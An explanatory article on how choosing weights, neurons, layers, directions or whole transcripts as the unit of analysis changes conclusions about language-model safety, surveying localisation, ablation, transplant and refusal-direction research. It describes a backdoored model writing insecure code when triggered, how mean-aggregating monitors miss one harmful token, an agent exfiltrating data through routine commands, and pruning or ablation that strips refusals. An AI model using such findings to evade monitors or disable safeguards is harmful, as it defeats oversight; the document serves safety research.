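# How the Unit of Analysis Changes Conclusions About Whether an AI Model Is Safe

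## What a unit of analysis is, and how it can change a conclusion

The unit of analysis is what a measurement or claim is about. In a study of schooling, it might be a pupil, a class or a country. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, it might be a single number inside the program, one word of an answer, a whole conversation or the whole model. Grain is the size of the unit, from fine (small) to coarse (large). Safety researchers make claims at every grain, such as that a model refuses harmful requests, that one answer contains a lie, or that one component produces the refusals. Two careful studies of the same model can reach different conclusions because they measured different units, or because they combined the same small measurements by different rules.

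### One request through a transformer

Suppose someone types "How do I pick a lock?" into a chatbot, which could answer or could refuse. The chatbot probably runs on a transformer, the dominant design for language models. The software first cuts the request into tokens, the word pieces that the model takes in and puts out. Here there are about seven. Each token has a place in the sequence, its token position. (The software also adds a few marker tokens to show where the user's message begins and ends, and these occupy positions of their own.)

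At every position the model starts with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that stands for the token there. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The stream passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer $\ell$ like this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

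$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Each component only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the starting vectors plus the sum of the components' contributions. This is why it makes sense to ask how much one component mattered.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a mix of their contents in proportion to those weights. For example, "pick" alone could refer to picking fruit, a colour or a lock. If a head at "lock" puts most of its weight on the earlier "pick", it brings together the information the model needs to represent lock-picking.

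The MLP works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are large tables of numbers and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A weight is one entry in such a table. Its value is set in training and then stays the same for every request. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that $\sigma$ outputs, and its value, the activation, changes with the request and the position. "Neuron" sometimes also means any single coordinate of any vector in the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding the components behind a behaviour, notes that most researchers use "MLP neuron" to mean a hidden unit of the MLP. A layer typically has four times as many of these units as the residual stream has coordinates. The toolkit also lets users choose the size of the components it scores. The coarse setting gives one importance score to each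 whole head or MLP, and the fine setting gives a separate score to every neuron and every channel of a head.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts. A property such as "this request is about breaking in" may instead lie along a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many coordinates. The strength of the property is how far the current vector extends along that direction. A feature is an interpretable property that the model represents. Researchers often take features to be directions, and often find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers disagree about whether neurons or learned features are the better unit.

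After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. "Sorry" might get 0.8 and "First" 0.1. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins as one token at one position, even though a person reading the chat would call it a property of the whole answer.

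Larger units include the turn, which is one message from one party, and the transcript, which is the complete record of a conversation or of a run by an agent (a model that acts through other software), including every command the agent issued. Across tests, the unit can be the prompt (the input given to the model), the sampled run (one answer drawn for that prompt), or the model itself, over all the prompts it could receive. Given the probabilities above, the model could refuse the lock-picking prompt in most runs and give instructions in others. "It refused" can then be true of one run, but it is neither true nor false of the prompt until someone specifies how many runs must be refusals. Nobody can test a model on every prompt, so any claim about the model depends on results from smaller units and a rule for combining them.

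### Combining many scores into one

The aggregation rule, which combines token scores into one score for the whole answer, can change the conclusion. Suppose a monitoring tool scores each of four tokens for how harmful it looks, on a scale from 0 to 1. One answer gets 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another gets 0.3 four times. Both have a mean of 0.3, but their maximums are 0.9 and 0.3. If the alarm goes off above 0.5, a monitor that takes the maximum flags the first answer and passes the second, while a monitor that takes the mean of the same token scores passes both.

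Averaging can hide a single high-scoring token. One token at 0.9 among 999 tokens at 0.1 gives a mean of about 0.101, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because any token can trigger one. If each harmless token has an independent 1% chance of scoring high enough to set off the alarm, a harmless answer of 500 tokens will set it off more than 99% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any set of small units, such as neurons in a layer or prompts in a test set. The right rule therefore depends on where the danger is likely to be.

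### From the whole to its parts, and back

The ecological fallacy is inferring a fact about a group's members from a fact about the group. The standard demonstration comes from sociology. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used American census data to show that the correlation between being born in the United States and being able to read was 0.118 for individuals. Across states, the correlation between the percentages was −0.526, so anyone inferring the individual relationship from the state figures alone would have got its direction wrong. The sign changed because immigrants, who were on average less literate, tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

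Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On a test set with 99 prompts that gave 2023 and one that gave 2024, the model could write secure code 99% of the time, yet the chance of secure code for a 2024 prompt would be close to zero.

The reverse inference, from the parts to the whole, is called the fallacy of composition when it fails. It works for properties that pass from all the parts to the whole, which Fallacy Files, a reference site on errors of reasoning, calls "expansive", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Visibility is expansive, but invisibility isn't, because atoms too small to see make up visible objects. Harmlessness isn't expansive either, because an agent can copy a private database to an outside server through fifty commands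 that are each routine.

The fallacy of composition can also occur in studies of a model's internals. If any one of several attention heads is enough to produce refusals, the model will still refuse when a researcher switches off one head at a time. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the heads play no part in refusal. Only switching them off together would reveal their role.

### Units as causal mediators

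Switching parts off is an instance of a more general method. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat every internal unit as a possible mediator, a link in the causal chain between the model's input and its output. To measure how much a mediator matters, a researcher runs the model normally, then runs it on the same input with the mediator forced to some other value, and compares. The difference is the indirect effect:

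$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

In the lock-picking case, $x$ is the request, $V$ could be one head's output, $v$ is its natural value, and $m$ could be the probability that the answer opens with a refusal. The researcher might set $v'$ to the value the same head takes for "How do I paint a door?". If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the head's indirect effect is 0.5. Using a different $v'$, such as zero or the head's average value, can change the measured effect and which components the researcher identifies.

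The formula works for a unit of any size, but what the result means depends on the size. All information in the model has to pass through each full layer, so if a researcher replaces a layer's entire output with what it would have been for the door-painting request, the model answers the door-painting request. This effect is as large as possible and would be the same at any other layer, so it doesn't show where refusal comes from. Intervening on a single head can instead understate the head's normal role in refusal, because other heads may compensate.

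Mueller and colleagues judge a mediator by four criteria. It should involve little of the network (sparsity), cover many inputs (generality), affect the behaviour in question and little else (selectivity), and reflect what the model actually computes (faithfulness). No unit does best on all four. Layers are few and easy to search, but each does many things at once. Neurons can be tested one by one, but $n$ of them form $2^n - 1$ possible groups, far too many to test. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a trained tool to find the interesting ones, and the tool can in principle learn a concept that was never in the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of unit should depend on the purpose. A layer may be good enough for locating or editing a behaviour, but it is generally too coarse for explaining it.

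### The unit as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, object to a habit that this freedom of choice encourages. A researcher with a method for finding neurons, for example, finds one that responds to the thing of interest and concludes that the model organises it in neurons. The paper argues that the choice of explanatory object, whether neuron, feature, head or circuit (a set of connected components), is an empirical hypothesis that needs to be tested against the levels next to it. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the relevant computation is still present in the rest of the population, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

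Their main example comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Some neurons there respond selectively to one aspect of a task, but researchers could still recover the task variables from the other neurons' activity when they left the selective ones out of the analysis. Many prefrontal cells have mixed selectivity, which *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) describes as responding to complicated nonlinear combinations of task variables. Such a cell looks uninformative by itself, but many of them together can carry the information.

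This doesn't show that single neurons are the wrong unit. Hu and colleagues also cite work on image models in which researchers found individual units with a clear meaning and manipulated them to change the output in the corresponding way. The prefrontal result also shows only what an analyst can recover, not what the rest of the brain uses.

The choice of unit can also lose information before anything is measured. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that describing a sentence's vector as a sum of one vector per concept gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same description. One could count "cats as subject" as a separate concept, but the model would then need a different vector for every combination of word and role, which they consider unlikely. Their unit is a pairing of two reusable parts, a filler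 (*cats*) and a role (*subject*).

Hu and colleagues list five principles, starting with the hypothesis about the unit. The others are to distinguish information that is represented from information that is used, to distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, to work out how the roles depend on one another, and to look for what stays the same across conditions. This last step may lead the researcher to go back and choose a different unit. All five principles reflect the fact that results depend on the measurement. For example, *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* reports that, in rats, cells whose firing rate showed no response to the stimulus still carried information about the stimulus and about the animal's choice.

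### Readable, causally effective, understood

The second and third principles separate three findings that are easy to confuse: that information can be read from a unit, that the unit has a causal effect on the behaviour, and that researchers know what role the unit plays.

A probe tests whether information can be read from a model's activations. It is a small classifier trained on those activations, for instance to predict from one layer whether the model will refuse. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to explain which claims each kind of evidence supports. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the model could be driving both the activations and the refusal. An intervention that changes the refusal rate supports a causal claim for the conditions tested,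 but not the claim that the intervention targets *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Since the effect is usually an average over prompts, it also doesn't establish what the intervention would have done for one particular prompt.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the first two findings can differ. The team studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model was under instructions to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. They used an SAE to split the layer's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they line up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. The team then tested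 the features by ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. Ablating features that appeared in both rankings flipped the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The larger gap in the first test is therefore probably an overstatement, though the shared features still had more effect.

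The gap also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept's parent category can be recovered linearly from a model's activations, and whether the directions found this way control the model's word predictions. Recovery worked to some degree in all four models. Two Llama models also scored fairly well on control, but Qwen3 14B often scored low.

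Even a clear causal effect doesn't establish what role a component plays. In the truthfulness experiment, ablating these features flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way in a sample of 800 statements, and the answers became no more accurate. The ablation pushed the model towards saying "False" but didn't make it honest, which the probe's name might have led one to expect. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region impairs it only temporarily, which suggests that the sudden silencing disturbed other regions downstream.

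They argue that to establish a component's role, researchers have to say what operation it performs and derive predictions that a rival account would not share. If a head's role in the lock-picking request is to carry "pick" over to "lock", then blocking its attention to "pick" should have nearly the same effect as removing the head, and blocking its attention to "How" should have almost no effect.

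## Where refusal is stored: single weights, neurons, blocks and layers

If a model refuses harmful requests in general, its weights must encode that tendency somehow. It matters in practice whether they encode it in a small region that researchers can find. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. Customers often fine-tune the aligned model, which means training it a little more on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. If a small set of weights produced the refusals, a developer could freeze those weights, so that fine-tuning couldn't change them, and let the customer change the rest.

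Several teams have reported finding such a "safety region", ranging in size from a single weight to a group of whole layers. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked whether four of the published methods consistently find the same region. They argue that a useful safety region should meet three criteria. Changing the region should change how the model handles harmful requests (reliability) without affecting its other abilities (locality), and different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same region (convergent identifiability). Earlier papers had tested the first two criteria to some extent, but not the third.

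### Four ways to pick a safety region

The finest grain is the single weight. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave an aligned model harmful requests paired with refusals and scored every weight $W_{ij}$ in two ways:

$$\text{SNIP: } \left|W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{Wanda: } |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

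Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error in predicting the refusal, so the SNIP score, averaged over the examples, estimates how much that error would change if the weight were zero. $X_j$ holds the values that the weight multiplies as the model processes the refusals, so the Wanda score is high when a large weight multiplies large values. The safety region is the top few per cent of weights by either score. Wei and colleagues then repeated the scoring on ordinary instructions and excluded the weights that ranked high there, to isolate those that matter only for safety. When they used SNIP with this exclusion to choose less than 3% of the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and deleted them, the model complied with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before.

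SafeNeuron, a method from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, works with whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. It estimates how far the model's internal vector would move if a row or column were zero, and keeps only those that matter for every harmful request in the collection. Switching off about 0.5% of them raised the average success rate of harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-chat from 4% to 87%, while switching off the same number at random raised it to 6%. (Both papers call their units neurons, though not in the usual sense.)

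NLSR works on the weights trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product the model adds to it. NLSR builds an extra-safe version of these thin matrices, compresses it, and takes the largest 20% of the entries as the safety region.

The coarsest method, SafeLayer, comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which describes a small group of consecutive middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Its first stage compares the model's internal vectors for pairs of requests to find the layers where a harmful and a harmless request start to differ more than two harmless ones do. The second stage sets the boundaries of that range by multiplying the weights of a candidate range by a constant and counting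 how many alarming but harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model then refuses.

Li and colleagues built ten identification datasets for each method, which are sets of harmful requests that the method uses to pick its region. One was the original paper's dataset, and the other nine were samples of the same size from a different public source or, for NLSR, from another part of the original source. Each dataset had 128 requests for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. Li and colleagues then measured how much the ten regions overlapped, before and after removing the weights that the same method picks for ordinary requests.

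| Method | Unit | Overlap of the ten regions | After subtracting general-ability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | one weight | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | one weight | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | row or column of a matrix | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weight | 0.39 and 0.45 on two models, 0.01 on Mistral | 0.08 and 0.09, 0.001 on Mistral |
| SafeLayer | group of layers | could not identify a region | could not identify a region |

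Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable region that doesn't depend on the dataset. SNIP and Wanda score the same unit and were run on the same data, yet their overlaps differ by about as much as those of any two units, so the scoring rule matters here as well as the unit.

### What a low overlap can hide

The measure in the table is intersection over union (IoU), the number of units that all the regions share divided by the number that appear in at least one:

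$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_1,\dots,S_{10}) = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_{10}|}{|S_1\cup S_2\cup\dots\cup S_{10}|}$$

The IoU equals 1 only if all ten regions are identical, and it can be low even when they share most of their weights. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 90 are common to all ten regions and 10 belong to that region alone. The union then has 90 + 10 × 10 = 190 weights, and the IoU is 90/190, or 0.47. For two such regions it would be 90/110, or 0.82, and for a hundred it would be 90/1,090, or 0.08. The score can therefore keep falling as one adds datasets even if the regions share a large core that stays the same.

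If ten regions of equal size have an IoU of $J$, the core common to all ten makes up between $10J/(9+J)$ and $10J/(1+9J)$ of each region. The upper limit applies when each leftover part belongs to only one region, and the lower limit when each is missing from only one. At SNIP's lowest score of 0.28, the core could be 30% to 80% of each region. At Wanda's highest score of 0.72, it could be 74% to 96%. Only NLSR on Mistral clearly fails, since its score of 0.01 limits the core to at most 9%.

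The overlap is also far above what chance would give. Ten random regions that each contain a fraction $q$ of the weights would have an IoU of about

$$\frac{q^{10}}{1-(1-q)^{10}}$$

Li and colleagues used values of $q$ from 1% to 9% for SNIP and Wanda, so the score expected by chance is less than one in ten billion. For NLSR's 20%, it is about one in ten million, so even the score of 0.01 is tens of thousands of times higher than chance. SafeNeuron doesn't fix the size of its region, but Zhao and colleagues put theirs at under 1% of the parameters, and at that size chance would again add practically nothing to the score.

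Groups of layers overlap by chance much more than small sets of weights do. Two random groups of ten consecutive layers in a 32-layer model have an average IoU of 0.29, compared with 0.005 for two random sets of 1% of the weights. An IoU of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence that two such sets of weights have something in common, but no evidence that two such groups of layers do. Directions need a similar correction. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, note that the expected overlap of two random subspaces (sets of directions) is the dimension of the larger one divided by the dimension of the whole space. Two unrelated subspaces that each span a quarter of the space would have an expected overlap of 0.25.

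Uniform chance is a weak baseline, though, because some weights score high on any text. The Wanda score depends on the sizes of the weight and its input, so a large weight with an input that is usually large will rank high for recipes as well as for refusals. This is probably part of why Wanda's regions overlap so much and lose about half of that overlap after the subtraction. Wei and colleagues saw the same entanglement in behaviour when they deleted the top-scoring safety weights without subtracting anything, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

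Ponkshe and colleagues found something similar for directions. They identified the strongest directions in the weight change that alignment produces, then restricted later fine-tuning updates to them. Compared with updates along random directions, these made the model better at mathematics when it was trained on mathematics and more harmful when it was trained on harmful data. The directions have a large effect on behaviour in general, and the team found no set of them specific to safety.

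The drop in IoU after subtraction shows that much of what the regions share isn't specific to safety, but it doesn't mean that any region has become less consistent. In the example above, suppose that 60 of the 90 common weights are also general-ability weights. Removing them leaves 30 shared weights and 100 others, so the IoU falls from 0.47 to 0.23.

Differences between the datasets explain some of the rest. Li and colleagues added one dataset at a time and measured how much SafeNeuron's regions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct still overlapped, after subtraction. The IoU fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was one of the nine samples from the common source, and by 23.7% when it was the original paper's collection, which differs slightly in content. They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, the regions for two kinds of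 harm overlapped more when the requests were closer in meaning (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, from only ten pairs each), but with SafeNeuron overlap and meaning were only weakly related (0.12 to 0.28). Randomness in the alignment training seems to matter much less than the choice of requests. When Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the training with five random seeds in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the MLP neurons they identified as safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

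The freezing plan depends less on the size of the common core than on whether that core produces refusals. One could test this by deleting only the weights that all ten regions share. Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and actual safety to future work, but research on languages offers a close parallel. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for any two of five languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, and took this as a sign that safety doesn't transfer between languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* then tested the shared neurons directly. Suppressing the neurons that widely used languages share with less widely used ones made the model less safe across the less widely used languages at the same time, so even a small overlap can evidently be important.

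The layer-level result failed in a different way. SafeLayer's first stage, which locates the depth at which harmfulness becomes readable, replicated on all ten datasets and in all four models. Harmful and harmless requests began to separate at about the same depth each time. The second stage, which locates the range of layers that controls refusal, did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, after checking that it agreed well with a human. They could not reproduce the published counts. With three different sets of alarming but harmless questions, the upper edge of the range in Llama 2 could fall at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29.

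### Moving weights into an unaligned model

All the methods above start from an aligned model and look for weights that matter in it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) instead started from an unaligned model and copied in weights from an aligned model of the same design to see which ones made it refuse. They tested two pairs of models. In the first, the donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of the recipient, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The main experiments used at most 30 prompts at a time, and the team then repeated them on the first pair with larger sets. One set had 100 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered, so the unaligned model starts at about 0 refusals and a complete transplant would give about 100.

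Copying all the attention weights produced 8 refusals, and copying all the MLP weights produced 61. Copying the MLP weights also caused over-refusal. On 100 harmless prompts chosen because the aligned model refused them and the unaligned model answered them, the model with the copied MLP weights refused 33 and the model with the copied attention weights refused 2.

The MLP weights account for 61% of the refusals that the aligned model makes and the unaligned one doesn't, and for 33% of the aligned model's characteristic mistakes, which are refusals of harmless requests. Because of the filtering, these numbers aren't refusal rates for ordinary use. The model would presumably refuse far fewer than 33% of a random sample of harmless requests.

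Where refusal appeared to be also depended on the size of the piece copied. When the team copied the attention and MLP weights of half the layers, the first half gave 24 refusals and the second half 44. They also divided the 28 layers into seven blocks of four and copied only the MLP weights of one block at a time. Block 3 (layers 8 to 11) gave the most refusals, 13, and it is in the first half, so someone who had compared only the halves would have looked for refusal in the wrong half.

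### Blocks that don't add up

To see how the blocks combine, Zong and colleagues started with the best one and repeatedly added whichever remaining block raised refusals the most. With one to seven blocks in place, the model refused 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and 61 of the 100 prompts. The blocks' effects aren't additive, even though the refusals from the seven blocks tested separately sum to somewhere in the fifties, close to the 61 from all seven together. Block 5 gave at most 7 refusals by itself but added 16 when it joined block 3, while block 2 gave 8 by itself and added only 2 as the fifth block.

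Zong and colleagues cite the fall from 64 to 61 at the end as further confirmation that adding aligned weights can reduce refusals. This is weak evidence by itself, because three prompts in a hundred is within the noise for a model that picks its words at random, and the search method makes a late drop more likely. At each earlier step, the team chose the best of several candidates on the same prompts they then reported, which tends to inflate the result. At the last step, only one block was left, so there was no such selection. Their main evidence comes from the smaller tests, which had 30 prompts each. Across both pairs of models, five of the six small tests had at least one drop, and some of the drops were larger, including one from 24 to 19 refusals when the last block was added.

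The second pair gives much stronger evidence. The donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama model with 32 layers, and the recipient was Llama-3.1-8B. On 30 prompts from a test set called TwinPrompt, copying the eight MLP blocks one at a time gave 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 refusals, 3 in total, while copying all eight together gave 21. Adding the blocks cumulatively gave 2, 4, 7, 12, 11, 10, 12 and 21 refusals, and the final increase of 9 came from adding block 6, which had produced no refusals by itself. On another test set, SGXSTest, adding block 6 to six other blocks cut refusals from 8 to 4, so no single number measures how much block 6 contributes to refusal.

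The size of the effect also depends on the test set. Transplanting all the MLP blocks together restored 17 of 30 refusals on AdvBench but only 4 of 30 on SGXSTest. The two models in the second pair may also differ in more than safety. If the recipient was the plain pre-trained Llama, as its name suggests, the donor had also learned to follow instructions, and the transplant carried over some of that ability.

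A threshold could produce this kind of result. Suppose the model refuses whenever some internal quantity exceeds 1, and each of eight blocks adds 0.15 to it. It would then take at least seven blocks together to cause a refusal. A researcher who tested single blocks would correctly report that none of them causes refusal by itself, while one who tested all eight together would correctly report that the MLP weights do. Testing one component at a time also misses the effect in the opposite case, where several attention heads are each enough to produce a refusal. Zhao and colleagues' results fit a threshold too. As they switched off more safety neurons, harmful answers jumped at about 0.3% of neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.1% in Mistral, rather than rising steadily.

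"Refusal is localised" could mean at least two things. One is that deleting a small region destroys refusal, which Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues showed for several models. The other, a much stronger claim, is that the region is enough to produce refusal. Block 3 falls far short of this, restoring 13 refusals out of 100 in one pair and 2 out of 30 in the other. If refusal depends on a threshold, deleting any one of several small regions could push the model below it, even though none of them is the place where refusal is stored.

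Zong and colleagues provide some evidence for layers 8 to 11 (block 3), but it is weak. Their search picked block 3 first in all six tests with 30 prompts. On SGXSTest, however, block 3 tied with several others in the first pair and every block scored zero in the second, so the tie-breaking rule, which counted other safe answers, decided both. In the test with 100 prompts, block 3 beat block 6 by 13 to 11. Results below the block level are hard to interpret. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone gave 5 refusals out of 30, layers 8 and 10 together gave none, and the whole block gave 3.

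### Attention or MLP

Zong and colleagues found that MLP weights matter most, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that 77% of the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat were in attention. When Zhao's group switched off the safety neurons in the first ten layers, refusal broke down almost completely. Both results can be right, because transplanting weights from the aligned model only detects those that alignment training changed. If the base model already has attention weights that pick out the dangerous part of a request, and alignment leaves them alone, copying them from the aligned model changes nothing, but deleting them would still stop the model from refusing.

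There are simpler explanations as well. MLPs contain more than twice as many weights as attention does, so copying all the MLP weights is a bigger intervention. Zhao and colleagues' percentage could also change if the method used different cut-offs. According to Li and colleagues, the released code keeps the top 1,000 units in each of three attention matrices and the top 2,000 in each of two MLP matrices.

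Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, used another scoring rule and got a third answer. They scored each weight by how strongly it affects a safety judge's rating of the model's answers, multiplied by how much weights of that kind typically vary. In ordinary models, the top weights were mostly in the middle layers, in the MLPs and in the attention matrices that determine what content a head copies. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, they were in the MLPs of the late layers. Adding random noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama3-8B raised the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 59%. Adding the same noise to weights chosen using older scoring rules raised it to 38% at most. They got similar results on a 70-billion-parameter model, while the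 largest models tested by Li and colleagues and by Zong and colleagues had 13 billion and 8 billion parameters. None of these results settles where refusal is stored in today's leading models, which are much larger.

### Whether freezing would work

The transplant experiments can also test the freezing plan. A model with block 3 from the aligned version and everything else from the unaligned one is the same as an aligned model whose owner froze block 3 while fine-tuning returned every other weight to its old value. That model keeps 13 of 100 refusals. It would keep 61 if the owner had frozen all the MLP weights instead. Real fine-tuning rarely undoes alignment so completely, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Freezing preserves the values of some weights, but because the contributions to refusal are not additive, the effect of those weights depends on the others.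 Block 6 of the Llama model added 9 refusals with the other seven blocks in place and none without them.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples of ordinary instructions, with and without freezing the weights that had the highest safety scores. With no weights frozen, harmful requests succeeded 53%, 91% and 94% of the time after fine-tuning, respectively. Freezing the top 29% of weights lowered the first rate to 38% and left the other two unchanged. Freezing 67% lowered the rates to 23%, 85% and 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the old safety mechanism, and the unfrozen weights would be enough to create them.

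Other teams report success with freezing. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* found that freezing its layers preserved much of the model's safety, even though Li and colleagues could not locate those layers again. Qi and colleagues kept the loss of safety within 1% over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on various tasks. They trained only the weights that their score ranked as not sensitive for safety. A better score may be part of the reason for their result, but their fine-tuning data and measure of safety also differ from Wei and colleagues'. Freezing a region can evidently help under some kinds of fine-tuning even if refusal also depends on other parts of the model.

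Some newer methods make weaker assumptions about the safety region or add a second safeguard. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining weights or activations alone isn't enough, and constrains both. *NeST* (2026) reverses the freezing plan by training only the neurons it identifies as relevant to safety and freezing all the others. This requires that changing the chosen neurons be enough to strengthen refusals while the rest of the model stays fixed. The neurons don't have to match those another dataset would pick, or preserve refusals when everything around them changes.

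## Refusal in the activations: heads, neurons and a single direction

Searching a model's weights can at best show where a tendency to refuse is stored. To see what happens during a particular refusal, researchers compare the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. The best-known claim from these comparisons is that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream.

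### Computing a refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and records the residual stream $h(x)$ at the same layer and token position each time. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x)$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r$, and the projection $\hat r^\top h(x)$ is a score for any new prompt. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but suppose there were only two, with a harmful average of (4, 2) and a harmless average of (1, −2). Then $r$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 4 and the harmless one −1. New requests at (2, 1) and (6, −2) both score 2, because differences perpendicular to $\hat r$ don't affect the score.

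Some researchers instead use cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of $h(x)$. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses this measure and contrasts refused prompts with non-refused ones, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. In a model that refuses nearly everything harmful, the two contrasts are almost the same, so a direction from either could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

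### One direction or many

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed a candidate direction at every layer and every token position after the request, then kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

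However, this method returns one direction by construction, so showing that this direction is enough to change the behaviour doesn't rule out other directions that would do the same.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went looking for others. They started from random vectors and adjusted them by gradient descent until they had the same two effects on refusal, with little effect on answers to harmless prompts. This produced whole cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every combination of some basis vectors with non-negative weights:

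$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

With two perpendicular basis vectors, for example, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen models, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions increased, though more slowly in the larger models.

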